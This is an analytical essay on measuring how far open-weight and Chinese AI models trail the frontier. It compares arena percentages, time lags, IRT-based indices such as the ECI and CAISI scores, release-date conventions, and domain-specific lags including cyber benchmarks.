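The most widely repeated arena figure of 2026 is the best American model's 2.7% lead over the best Chinese one. It comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which used arena ratings exported in March 2026 with style control on. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The difference is 39 points, or 2.7% of the lower score.

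This percentage has no useful meaning, because the zero point of the rating scale is arbitrary. Only differences between ratings affect the predicted votes. If the arena subtracted 1,000 points from every model, the two would have 503 and 464 points, and the gap would be 8.4%. If it added 1,000, the gap would be 1.6%, even though the voters' preferences hadn't changed.

The percentage also depends on which rating is the denominator. The report gives the lead of the best closed model over GLM-5, the best open-weight model, as 3.3% in its summary and 3.4% in its main text. Both figures come from the same 49-point gap, apparently divided by the higher rating in the summary and by the lower one in the main text. The last column below converts the report's rating differences into a measure with a clear interpretation.

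| Date | Models | Difference | AI Index percentage | Expected votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B | 174 points | 15.2% | 73% |
| February 2025 | o1 and DeepSeek-R1 | 5 points | 0.4% | 51% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview | 39 points | 2.7% | 56% |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 | 49 points | 3.4% | 57% |

Press coverage also compared unlike units. TNW (2026) reported that the gap between the two countries had "collapsed" to 2.7%, from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The earlier figures are differences in benchmark scores, so they can't be compared with a percentage of an arena rating. In the arena data, the American lead grew from 5 points in February 2025 to 39 in March 2026, although Stanford HAI notes that it fluctuated in between. It would be more accurate to report that, in March 2026,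 voters could be expected to prefer the American model on the arena's prompts about 56% of the time.

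## How many months earlier had other models reached the same score?

Score gaps on different tests have different units, so there is no direct way to compare a gap of 39 arena points with one of 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. Expressing the distance as time avoids this problem, since a month is the same length on every test. A model's time lag is

> lag = D − T

where D is the model's release date and T is the earliest date on which a comparison model scored at least as high.

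On a chart with time along the bottom and scores up the side, the best score so far among the comparison models forms a staircase. It stays flat until a better model comes out, then jumps. A new model that is behind the frontier is a dot below the stairs. The score gap is the vertical distance from the dot to the stairs, and the time lag is the horizontal distance back to them.

The same lag in months can mean a large or small gap in points, depending on how fast the best score is rising. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported that scores on its test of reasoning about IKEA furniture assembly had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months, and that open-weight models trailed by about seven months. If the best score rose steadily, by 5.2 points a month, a seven-month lag corresponds to a gap of about 36 points. On a test where the best score rose by one point a month, the same lag would correspond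 to a gap of 7 points.

Because T is the earliest date in the comparison group, adding models to the group can only lengthen the lag or leave it unchanged. For a university's model, it makes sense to include every released model, since an open-weight model may have reached the score before any closed one.

### Lag at release and lag today

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applies this method to major open-weight releases from May 2024 to December 2026. D is the day the developer published the weights, and T is the first day a publicly available closed model matched or exceeded the score.

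The scores come from the Artificial Analysis Progress Index v1. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an item response theory estimate, meaning that a statistical model infers general ability from results on many tests. Raschka chose it over the company's better-known Intelligence Index because the tests in the Intelligence Index change between versions. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index in July 2026 but 44 in September, after Artificial Analysis switched to a new set of tests. A lag calculated with T from the July scores and D from the September ones would be meaningless.

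Raschka found that several flagship models were roughly two to six months behind the frontier at release. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and the table lists four others.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | First closed model at or above its score | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | GPT-4o | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | o1-preview | 130 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
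| Amazon Ergo | 1 December 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

Raschka names the closed model for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo. For Llama and DeepSeek-R1, counting back the given number of days gives the release dates of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1.

These lags are sensitive to release dates because the frontier score rises in steps. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September 2026, was the first closed model to reach Kimi K3.1 Pro's 337 points. If Moonshot had published the same weights on 31 August, Kimi would have been ahead of every released closed model on this index and had no lag.

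Raschka also gives Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag on 3 December, which was 93 days. This is 29 days longer than its lag at release because the model had been out for 29 days. The lag at release shows how the model compared with others when it came out, and it changes only if the scores do. The current lag is the time since another model first reached the same level of ability, so it grows by a day every day. For the best open-weight model, the current lag drops only when a better open-weight model comes out.

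Comparing two models with different release dates requires current lags. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model overall and Ergo the best American one. Their current lags were 93 and 177 days, which is why Raschka puts the Chinese and American leaders about three months apart. Subtracting the lags at release would give 111 days instead of 84, because it would add the 27 days between the two releases to the difference. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led that day with 368 points, 31 more than Kimi and 45 more than Ergo. Ergo's lag was nearly twice Kimi's, but its score gap was only about one and a half times as large.

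The distinction also affects averages. Suppose a new open-weight leader arrives every 60 days, always 64 days behind. The average lag at release is 64 days, but the average current lag, taken day by day, is about 94 days, because the lag grows from 64 to 124 days before the next leader arrives. Epoch AI's four-month average is taken day by day, so it should be longer than the average lag at release for the same models.

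### Why Llama 3.1 405B was both 71 days and 16 months behind

An Epoch AI study, reported by TIME in 2024, found that Llama 3.1 405B matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. Raschka gives a lag of 71 days for the same model. The figures differ because they count from the releases of different earlier models, though both end on 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B.

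Raschka's figure is a backward lag, the time from when the first closed model reached Llama's score to Llama's release. The 16 months are a forward lag, the time from the release of a frontier model, GPT-4, until an open-weight model matched it. The two would be equal if Llama had scored exactly the same as GPT-4, but Llama seems to have passed it. Llama scored 129.1 on the ECI and the first GPT-4 scored 126.0, although the margin of error is wide. Closed models reached Llama's level later than GPT-4's, and on Raschka's index the first one did so 71 days before Llama's release.

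The forward lag is longer still when measured from an even older model. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, divides the history of language models into three eras and uses different tests for each. On the tests for the first era, open-weight models didn't catch up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B, which had a combined score of 86 against GPT-3.5 Turbo's 75.7.

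| What the clock measures | Starting point | Llama's lag |
|---|---|---|
| Age of Llama's own level | GPT-4o, May 2024 | 71 days |
| Time until an open-weight model matched GPT-4 | GPT-4, March 2023 | about 16 months |
| Time until one matched GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | about 20 months |

Llama was 71 days behind at release. The 16-month figure is more useful to a government that wants to know how long a new ability stays available only through companies' services. The Epoch AI study, as TIME quotes it, describes the lag as a "window" for assessing abilities before they appear in open models.

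The choice of test could account for part of the difference too. WeirdML is a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that Llama took more than a year to match GPT-4 on it, and that Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had significantly surpassed GPT-4 in the meantime. If Llama only equalled GPT-4 on WeirdML, its backward lag there was also more than a year.

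A model can have a short backward lag and still score below the model that sets T. Raschka's 130-day lag for DeepSeek-R1 is counted from o1-preview. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues used for reasoning models, however, R1 began 12.1 points behind, and DeepSeek closed that gap only with its May 2025 version, 8½ months after o1-preview. The two figures come from different tests, but both could be right even on a single test. R1 would have a 130-day lag if it scored higher than every closed model before o1-preview and no higher than o1-preview itself.

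### Gaps that are still open

A backward lag can be calculated on the day a model is released, but a forward lag isn't known until another model matches the frontier model's score. On 3 December 2026, no open-weight model had reached Claude Fable 5.2's 368 points, so the forward lag for that score was still growing.

Leaving such open gaps out of an average makes catching up look faster than it is. Suppose open-weight models matched one frontier model after four months and another after six, while a third has gone unmatched for nine months. The two completed gaps average five months, but the third will last at least nine, so the average of all three must be at least 6.3 months. Statisticians call a gap like the third "censored" and have methods that treat the nine months as a minimum instead of discarding them.

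Cloutier and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking when open-weight models matched the first closed model of each era. For reasoning models, this took 8½ months. For agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. They conclude that the time to catch up has halved with each era and call the trend "remarkably consistent". That seems too strong, because three eras give only two comparisons, and they acknowledge that picking the best model at a given time is subjective. The fall from 8½ months is close to a halving if the agent figure is 4.8 months, but not if it is six.

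### Lucky first scores

Benchmark scores contain some luck, which tends to make T too early. Suppose ten closed models each have a true score of 48 on some test, with a random error whose standard deviation is 2 points. Each model has a 16% chance of scoring 50 or more, and the chance that at least one of them does is 82%. The results will therefore probably show that a closed model had reached 50, although none had a true score that high.

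The same luck can also make D, the open-weight date, too early when an analyst searches many open-weight models for the first to reach 50. The two errors then partly cancel, but evaluators usually test more closed models than open ones, so the lag is still likely to be too long. A university measuring a single model of its own doesn't pick the luckiest of many scores, so nothing offsets the error in T.

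Repeating each test and averaging the results reduces the problem. Another option is to count near ties as matches, as Epoch AI does in its four-month estimate. Epoch AI says the estimate would rise to six months if the open-weight model had to score strictly higher than the closed one.

### Is the lag shrinking?

In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, Yaroslav Bulatov (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied the formula D − T to version 4.1 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The series includes only the open-weight models that outscored every earlier open-weight model, which were 23 of 324 as of 17 June 2026. The longest lag was 9.8 months, for DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024), whose score Claude 3 Opus had been the first to reach. The shortest was 2.2 months, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026). GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model in the snapshot, was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. This is compatible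 with the six months that Cloutier and colleagues found for GLM-5.2, because they counted from GPT-5.2, an older model.

The other 301 models would mostly have longer lags, since each scored no higher than some earlier open-weight model. The early part of the series is less reliable because version 4.1 of the index uses tests that are hard for today's models. Models from 2023 all score near the bottom, and their order is partly noise. One of them, Solar Mini, scored higher than models that were stronger at the time, and yaroslavvb removed it by hand.

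About six months before the end of 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended a similar falling line for lags on the Intelligence Index, which reached zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, then gave reasons to doubt this projection. When he repeated the analysis for 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed almost flat at just under five months. The lag on the coding index had shrunk from 15 months to one or two, while most of the others had grown moderately. Raschka's measurements from 3 December, the projected date, put the best open-weight model 93 days behind, though on a different index.

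In July 2026 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, announced that the performance gap between open models and the top proprietary ones had narrowed to 3%, and that open models were "no longer playing catch-up". In its updated September report, it put open models about 4.4 months behind. A small score gap can easily correspond to a lag of several months when many models score within a few points of one another.

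Mozilla calculated the 4.4 months differently. It used data from METR, a non-profit that measures models by their task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla fitted one trend to the horizons of closed models and another to those of open models. By this estimate, closed models can handle tasks that take human experts 8 to 12 hours, and open models reach the same level about four months later. Fitting trends reduces the influence of any single lucky score, but it makes the result depend on the shape of the curves.

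Mozilla's two curves have different slopes, so the lag between them can't stay at 4.4 months. The horizon of open models doubles every 3.9 months and that of closed models every 5.5. Each doubling therefore takes open models 1.6 months less, and after n more doublings the lag is

> lag = 4.4 − 1.6n months

This reaches zero at n = 2.75, which open models would reach in 2.75 × 3.9, or about 11 months. If the fit holds, open models will overtake closed ones within a year. Like Dborin's line, this is an extrapolation, and small errors in the two doubling times would change the date a lot, so the estimate is better evidence about the recent past than about the coming year.

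Mozilla also has a stake in the result because it campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, has described the report as partly advocacy. But Epoch AI's range of four to six months gives the estimate some support.

Mozilla compared models through hosted services, but most organisations couldn't run the best open-weight models on their own machines. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes. On the Intelligence Index, the best open-weight model that fits on a single server was 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points below. For models that an ordinary organisation could run itself, the lag would be longer than 4.4 months.

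### Which date counts as the release?

A model may have several dates to choose from. A developer may announce it with a list of scores, then open it to selected customers, then to the public, and perhaps publish the weights last. Announcement and release can be months apart, as they were for o3.

In an extreme case, Google announced PaLM in April 2022, but Epoch AI still listed it as unreleased in 2025. PaLM was therefore part of the frontier from April 2022 if T is the announcement date, but never counts if T requires public access. The choice makes a large difference for models from 2022, when several of the largest language models were unavailable to the public.

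Errors can also arise because a company may use one name for models that it releases many months apart. Epoch AI's table of May 2026 lists a version of GPT-4o with an ECI score of 129.4, slightly above Llama 3.1 405B. That entry has two dates, 13 May 2024 for GPT-4o's first appearance and 20 November 2024 for the version with that score. Using the May date would put Llama 71 days behind a version that OpenAI released four months after Llama. Raschka's analysis also gives 71 days, but it used a different index, so the match doesn't show that he made this mistake. Similarly, the lag of about 20 months behind GPT-3.5 Turbo falls to about 13 months if measured from the June 2023 version.

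The most defensible general rule is to date both models from the first day the public could use the version that produced the score, whether through a service or by download. Raschka's rule is slightly different. He dates closed models from public access and open ones from the publication of their weights. If a developer offers a model through its website on 1 March and publishes the weights on 1 May, Raschka's rule makes the lag two months longer. His rule is better for studying misuse, because the developer can monitor and block users until the weights are out, but it is less suitable for judging how far behind the developer's technology is.

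### Models that companies have not released

Companies train models well before releasing them. Cloutier and colleagues report that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

If Mythos was already as capable in February as Fable 5 was at release, Anthropic had reached Amazon Ergo's level 289 days before Ergo came out, instead of 175. But Amazon must also have finished training Ergo some time before releasing it. A fair comparison of when the two companies reached the same level has to allow for both delays:

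> lag between finished models = lag between releases + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay

With a delay of 60 days for Ergo, for example, the lag would be 229 days. Developers rarely publish the dates this calculation needs.

Cloutier and colleagues mention these delays to answer the objection that closed developers may now spend longer on safety testing, which would delay their releases and make open models appear to catch up faster. They reply that long delays are not new, since GPT-4's delay was longer than the one they assume for Mythos. This is reasonable, but it is based on two models, and the date for one of them is a guess.

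A model that its developer shelves or restricts to a few customers can change the time lag without changing the score gap, or vice versa. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 337 points, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 reached on 1 September 2026. If another company had secretly had a model with 340 points since 1 June, Kimi's true lag at release would be 156 days instead of 64. Its score gap on 3 December would still be 31 points, because Fable 5.2 would still be the best model. If the secret model instead dated from October and had 390 points, Kimi's lag would still be 64 days, since Fable 5.1 had reached 337 earlier, but the score gap would grow to 53 points.

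Counting a secret model never shortens the lag or shrinks the score gap. Measurements based on released models are therefore minimum estimates of the distance to the best models in existence, if the scores are accurate. Epoch AI says its own figure may be too low partly because leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Raschka likewise warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Outsiders can't calculate how far off the estimates are without the companies' records.

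## How are many benchmarks combined, and why do the resulting lags differ?

Most of the lags in the previous section come from indices that combine many benchmarks. A plain average can mislead because evaluators rarely run every model on every test. A model that averages 80% on three easy tests may be weaker than one that averages 40% on three hard ones. An index therefore has to estimate test difficulty and model ability together, usually with item response theory (IRT), which psychologists developed for exams. For leading open-weight models in the spring of 2026, a measurement of this kind from the American government gave a lag of eight months behind the frontier, and one from Epoch AI gave four months.

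### One ability, many tasks

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, uses the simplest version of IRT. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

> p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if the model's ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below. This is the same curve as in the arena's Bradley–Terry formula, with a task in place of the opposing model.

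The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds are e^(θ − δ), so when two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels:

> odds for model 1 / odds for model 2 = e^(θ₁ − θ₂)

A lead of one unit therefore multiplies the odds by 2.7 on every task, easy or hard. This is an assumption of the method, and a real model can deviate from it by being good at one subject and poor at another.

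Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a program estimates them. It starts with arbitrary values, compares the predicted probabilities with the recorded successes and failures, and adjusts the values until the predictions fit the results as well as possible. Tasks that only strong models solve end up with high difficulties, and models that solve them end up with high abilities. As with arena ratings, only differences are meaningful. CAISI reports abilities on a scale like the arena's, where a 200-point increase triples the odds of success.

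### Linking models that never took the same test

Overlapping results allow a comparison between models that have no test in common. In the invented example below, an old model took only test X, a new model took only test Y, and a third model took both. For simplicity, all the questions within a test are equally hard.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | – | 0 |
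| Middle | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| New | – | 73% | 4 |

The old model scores 50% on X, so its ability equals X's difficulty, and both can be set to 0. The middle model scores 88% on X, which puts its ability two units higher, at 2. It scores 27% on Y, so Y's difficulty is one unit above its ability, at 3. The new model scores 73% on Y, which puts its ability one unit above Y's difficulty, at 4. The new model never took X, but the formula predicts that it would score 98%.

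The whole chain depends on the middle model. If its 88% on X was lucky and its true level was 73%, its ability would fall to 1, and the new model's would fall to 3. Such errors are less serious when many models overlap. Ho and colleagues, who developed the method behind the ECI, fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. They excluded models with scores on three or fewer of the benchmarks.

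### A slope for each benchmark

CAISI's fit uses results on individual tasks, while the ECI uses each model's total score on a benchmark. A total doesn't show how much the tasks vary in difficulty, so Ho and colleagues added a number for each benchmark:

> score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. The slope is steep when all the tasks are about equally hard, because a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to solving most of them. If the tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible, the same gain adds only a few solved tasks. When a model's ability rises from D to D + 1, its score goes from 50% to 73% with a slope of 1, and from 50% to 95% with a slope of 3. CAISI doesn't need the slope to account for the spread in task difficulty because it estimates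 a difficulty for every task.

Total scores are much easier to collect than task-by-task results, so the ECI can cover more models and tests. But its testing conditions are less controlled, because some of the scores come from outside evaluators who used different harnesses for different models. CAISI gave all models the same agent software and controlled their token budgets.

The combined score seems to capture something that single tests miss. It predicted METR's task horizons with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. But one number per model can't show where a model is unusually strong or weak. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the fit predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better.

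### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on 24 April 2026. CAISI tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains. Two were held-out tests: PortBench, which CAISI built, and a semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
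| Software | SWE-bench Verified (fixing real code) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting tools in another programming language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
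| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All | IRT score | 1,260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 800 ± 28 |

For V4's cyber result, CAISI ran only some of the tasks and used the IRT fit to estimate the rest. It ran V4 on cloud chips with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score to check for errors in the set-up. These steps matter because outside hosting services can degrade an open-weight model, and *How far behind are open models* warns that this may inflate the measured gap.

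Each domain has equal weight in the fit, and so does each benchmark within a domain. V4's score of 800 is 460 points below GPT-5.5's. Since 200 points triple the odds, the odds ratio is

> 3^(460/200) ≈ 12

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The "triple" is probably rounded, because 200 points multiply the odds by 3.16 on the usual chess scale. That would make the odds ratio 14.

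The odds ratios between benchmark totals are much smaller than 12. On the hacking challenges, GPT-5.5's 71% against V4's 32% is an odds ratio of only about 5. This is partly because totals mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose V4's chances on three tasks are 1%, 50% and 99%. Multiplying its odds by 12 gives GPT-5.5 chances of about 11%, 92% and 99.9%. V4's average is 50% and GPT-5.5's is 68%, so the odds ratio between the totals is only about 2. The gap between the models also varies by domain. They tie on PUMaC and are 39 points apart on hacking, and the factor of 12 is a compromise between such results.

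CAISI found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, released in August 2025, and so put V4 about 8 months behind. CAISI's chart also has a straight trend line for each country's record-setting models, and the American line is roughly 8 months ahead of the Chinese one.

The margin of error on V4's score has little effect on this lag. If V4 and GPT-5 have the same score, the frontier rose by about 460 points in the 8½ months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or 54 points a month. At that rate, the margin of 28 points equals about two weeks, far less than the differences between published estimates of the same model's lag.

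### DeepSeek's tests and the objections to CAISI's

DeepSeek's own choice of tests makes V4 look much closer to the frontier. According to CAISI, V4 is about as capable on those tests as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which came out about two months before it. DeepSeek's technical paper gives a larger lag, stating that V4 trails the best models by "approximately 3 to 6 months", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Yaroslav Bulatov calculated a lag of 2.2 months from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

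CAISI could reproduce DeepSeek's GPQA Diamond score, so the disagreement seems to be mainly about which benchmarks to count and how much weight to give each. V4 was more than 30 points behind GPT-5.5 on three of CAISI's nine benchmarks (hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2) and at most 7 points behind on the other six. Hacking and ARC-AGI-2 each get a fifth of the weight because each is the only benchmark in its domain, and PortBench gets a tenth, so these three make up half the total. With equal weights they would make up a third, and V4 would probably come out closer to the frontier.

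One objection is that CAISI, which is part of the American government, built two of these three benchmarks and could have chosen tasks that make a Chinese model look weak. Outsiders can't inspect one of the two. CAISI says it committed to its suite in advance and didn't select benchmarks based on results. That rules out dropping tests on which V4 did well, but it can't show that the original selection was balanced. ARC-AGI-2 is better evidence against the objection, because CAISI didn't build it and V4 was still 33 points behind.

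Before V4's release, Lambert (2026) made a broader criticism in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, arguing that treating the gap as a single distance hides which abilities the models cover. CAISI's table supports him. A customer would find little difference between V4 and GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but a large one in porting a program. The 8-month figure is a fair summary for the few users who consider the five domains equally important.

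The trend is also disputed. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, describe CAISI's result as showing a gap that grows over time. With straight trend lines, the gap grows whenever the American line is steeper. But the suite has changed a lot between evaluations. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, it used eight benchmarks in four domains, and only four of those benchmarks were among the nine results reported for V4. IRT can connect the old tests to the new ones, but if the new tests emphasise skills that Chinese developers have worked on less, the gap will appear to widen even if it is unchanged on the old tests.

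### Why four months and eight points don't match

For January to May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months and 8 ECI points behind, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. These two figures look inconsistent, because Epoch AI has put the recent growth of the best ECI score at 14 to 15 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take 6.4 to 6.9 months. Epoch AI also describes 8 points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 8½ months apart.

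The explanation lies in how the time lag treats near ties. For each day in the period, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. It tests significance with a bootstrap, repeatedly drawing benchmark scores at random from the full set, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and refitting the ECI each time. If the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of the refitted versions, it counts as having caught up.

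This rule is lenient, because a closed model can be ahead in 94% of the refitted versions and still count as matched. Requiring a higher central score gives the six months mentioned earlier, which is close to what the 8 points imply. The gap in points is the difference between central scores, with no allowance for ties, so most of the inconsistency disappears once months and points follow the same rule. The rest is small enough to come from rounding and the frontier's uneven advances.

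Allowing for ties shortens the lag from six months to four, a difference of about 2.4 points at the usual rate of growth. With this allowance, less certain scores also produce a shorter lag, because the open-weight model comes out ahead by chance more often. Six months is best read as the central estimate, and four months as close to the shortest lag compatible with the data.

Epoch AI's earlier estimates used different rules again. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported an average lag of 3.5 months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and a gap of 7 points (interval 0 to 14). It averaged the lag over score levels instead of days, measuring how long after the frontier open-weight models reached each level. Statistical ties again counted as matches, so DeepSeek-V2, with 125 points, counted as catching up with GPT-4, with 126, after about 14 months. Because both the method and the period changed, the rise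 from 3.5 to four months by 2026 is weak evidence that open-weight models have fallen further behind.

New benchmark results and a different treatment of reasoning settings can change old models' scores from one edition to the next. The October analysis described 7 points as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In that edition's table, o3 had 144.2 points at its highest setting and GPT-5 had 150.0 at medium, a gap of about 6 points. In the May 2026 table, GPT-5 still has 150.0 but o3 has 147.3, so the gap is less than 3 points.

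On the same index, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had been 4 to 14 months behind American ones since 2023, with a mean of 7. It averages the lag day by day and counts scores within 1 point of each other as equal. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4. Epoch AI says that the gap closely resembles the one between open-weight and closed models, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight. But 7 months is twice its October estimate for open-weight models. Some of the difference comes from the rules for ties and averaging, and some from Llama 3.1 405B, an American open-weight model that Epoch AI rated on par with the best closed model until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024.

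### From an uncertain score to a range of months

Index scores have margins of error, but these may not convert directly into months. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a central score of 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3. The table below compares each of these values with the central scores of closed models.

| Value for Kimi K2.6 | First closed model at or above it | Lag at release |
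|---|---|---|
| Lower bound, 148.4 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.4 months |
| Central, 151.6 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Upper bound, 159.3 | None before Kimi K2.6 | None |

The range from zero to more than eight months, which would make the measurement almost useless, is too wide because it varies Kimi's score while holding every other score fixed. Many of the errors are shared by the models. If the fit overestimates the difficulty of a benchmark that all the leading models took, it overestimates all their abilities, and the distances between them change much less.

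The intervals are some evidence of this. Kimi's extends 3.2 points below its central score and 7.7 above, Gemini 3 Pro's extends 2.7 below and 7.9 above, and GPT-5's extends 3.6 below and 7.6 above. The intervals would be unlikely to be lopsided in such a similar way if each model had its own separate errors. More plausibly, some versions of the fit stretch the top of the scale and raise all the leading models at once.

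Suppose one refitted version gives Kimi 149 points and Gemini 151, and another gives them 157 and 159. Kimi's score has moved by 8 points, but it is 2 points behind Gemini both times. If two scores have the same standard deviation, s, and their errors have a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

> s × √(2 × (1 − r))

If the two models' errors are independent, the error in the difference between their scores is 1.41s. If the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.45s, less than half the value used when the closed models' scores are treated as fixed. The 0.9 is only an illustration, because the true correlation can't be worked out from the published intervals. Epoch AI's bootstrap accounts for shared errors by comparing both models within each refitted version.

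The analyst could use the same approach to produce a proper range for one model, by calculating Kimi's lag in each refitted version and reporting the middle 90% of the results. That range would probably be narrower than zero to eight months, but not by a fixed proportion, because the frontier rises in steps. Kimi's central score is only 1.6 points above GPT-5's, and in any version where Kimi does not score above GPT-5, its lag jumps from about five months to more than eight.

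This calculation covers only the uncertainty in the scores that went into the index, not how the result would change with other kinds of tests. A direct comparison with CAISI's result for V4 is also hard because Epoch AI's May table has no ECI score for that model.

### The lag on cyber tasks

The same model can have very different lags in different domains. In CAISI's late 2025 evaluation, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on the SMT 2025 mathematics test, against 92% for GPT-5. On CVE-Bench, which tests the ability to attack known security flaws, Kimi scored 51%, against 67% for Claude Opus 4, a model released 5½ months earlier. Kimi was therefore about level with the frontier in mathematics but at least 5½ months behind in cybersecurity.

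CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) fits one IRT model to all its results and another to the cyber results alone. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. CAISI judged its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of about six months. Its cyber ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, a lag of just over four months.

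Z.ai's own assessment was again more favourable, placing GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On PortBench, however, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2 and 60% for the older Opus 4.6. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5–10% lower without it.

The two CAISI evaluations put the overall lag at eight months in April and six in June, but they don't establish that it fell, because some of the apparent improvement may come from the change of tests. The fit for GLM-5.2 left out ARC-AGI-2, one of V4's weakest results. On seven of the eight benchmarks used for both models, their scores were within about 2 points of each other, and GLM-5.2's clear lead was on hacking.

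Britain's AISI reached a similar result with its own tests of cyber ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some of the tests were narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. There were 70 of these, with five attempts at each. The other tests were cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. An attack on one range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

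| Model | Match on narrow tasks | Result on "The Last Ones" |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, almost 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

AISI and CAISI independently matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month figure for cyber ability more convincing. The longer lag on the range could mean that open-weight models are worse at sustaining a long attack, but AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it loses track of a long plan. V4 scored below a model that was already behind the frontier, so its lag on this range is at least seven months, although AISI's headline makes seven months look like the maximum.

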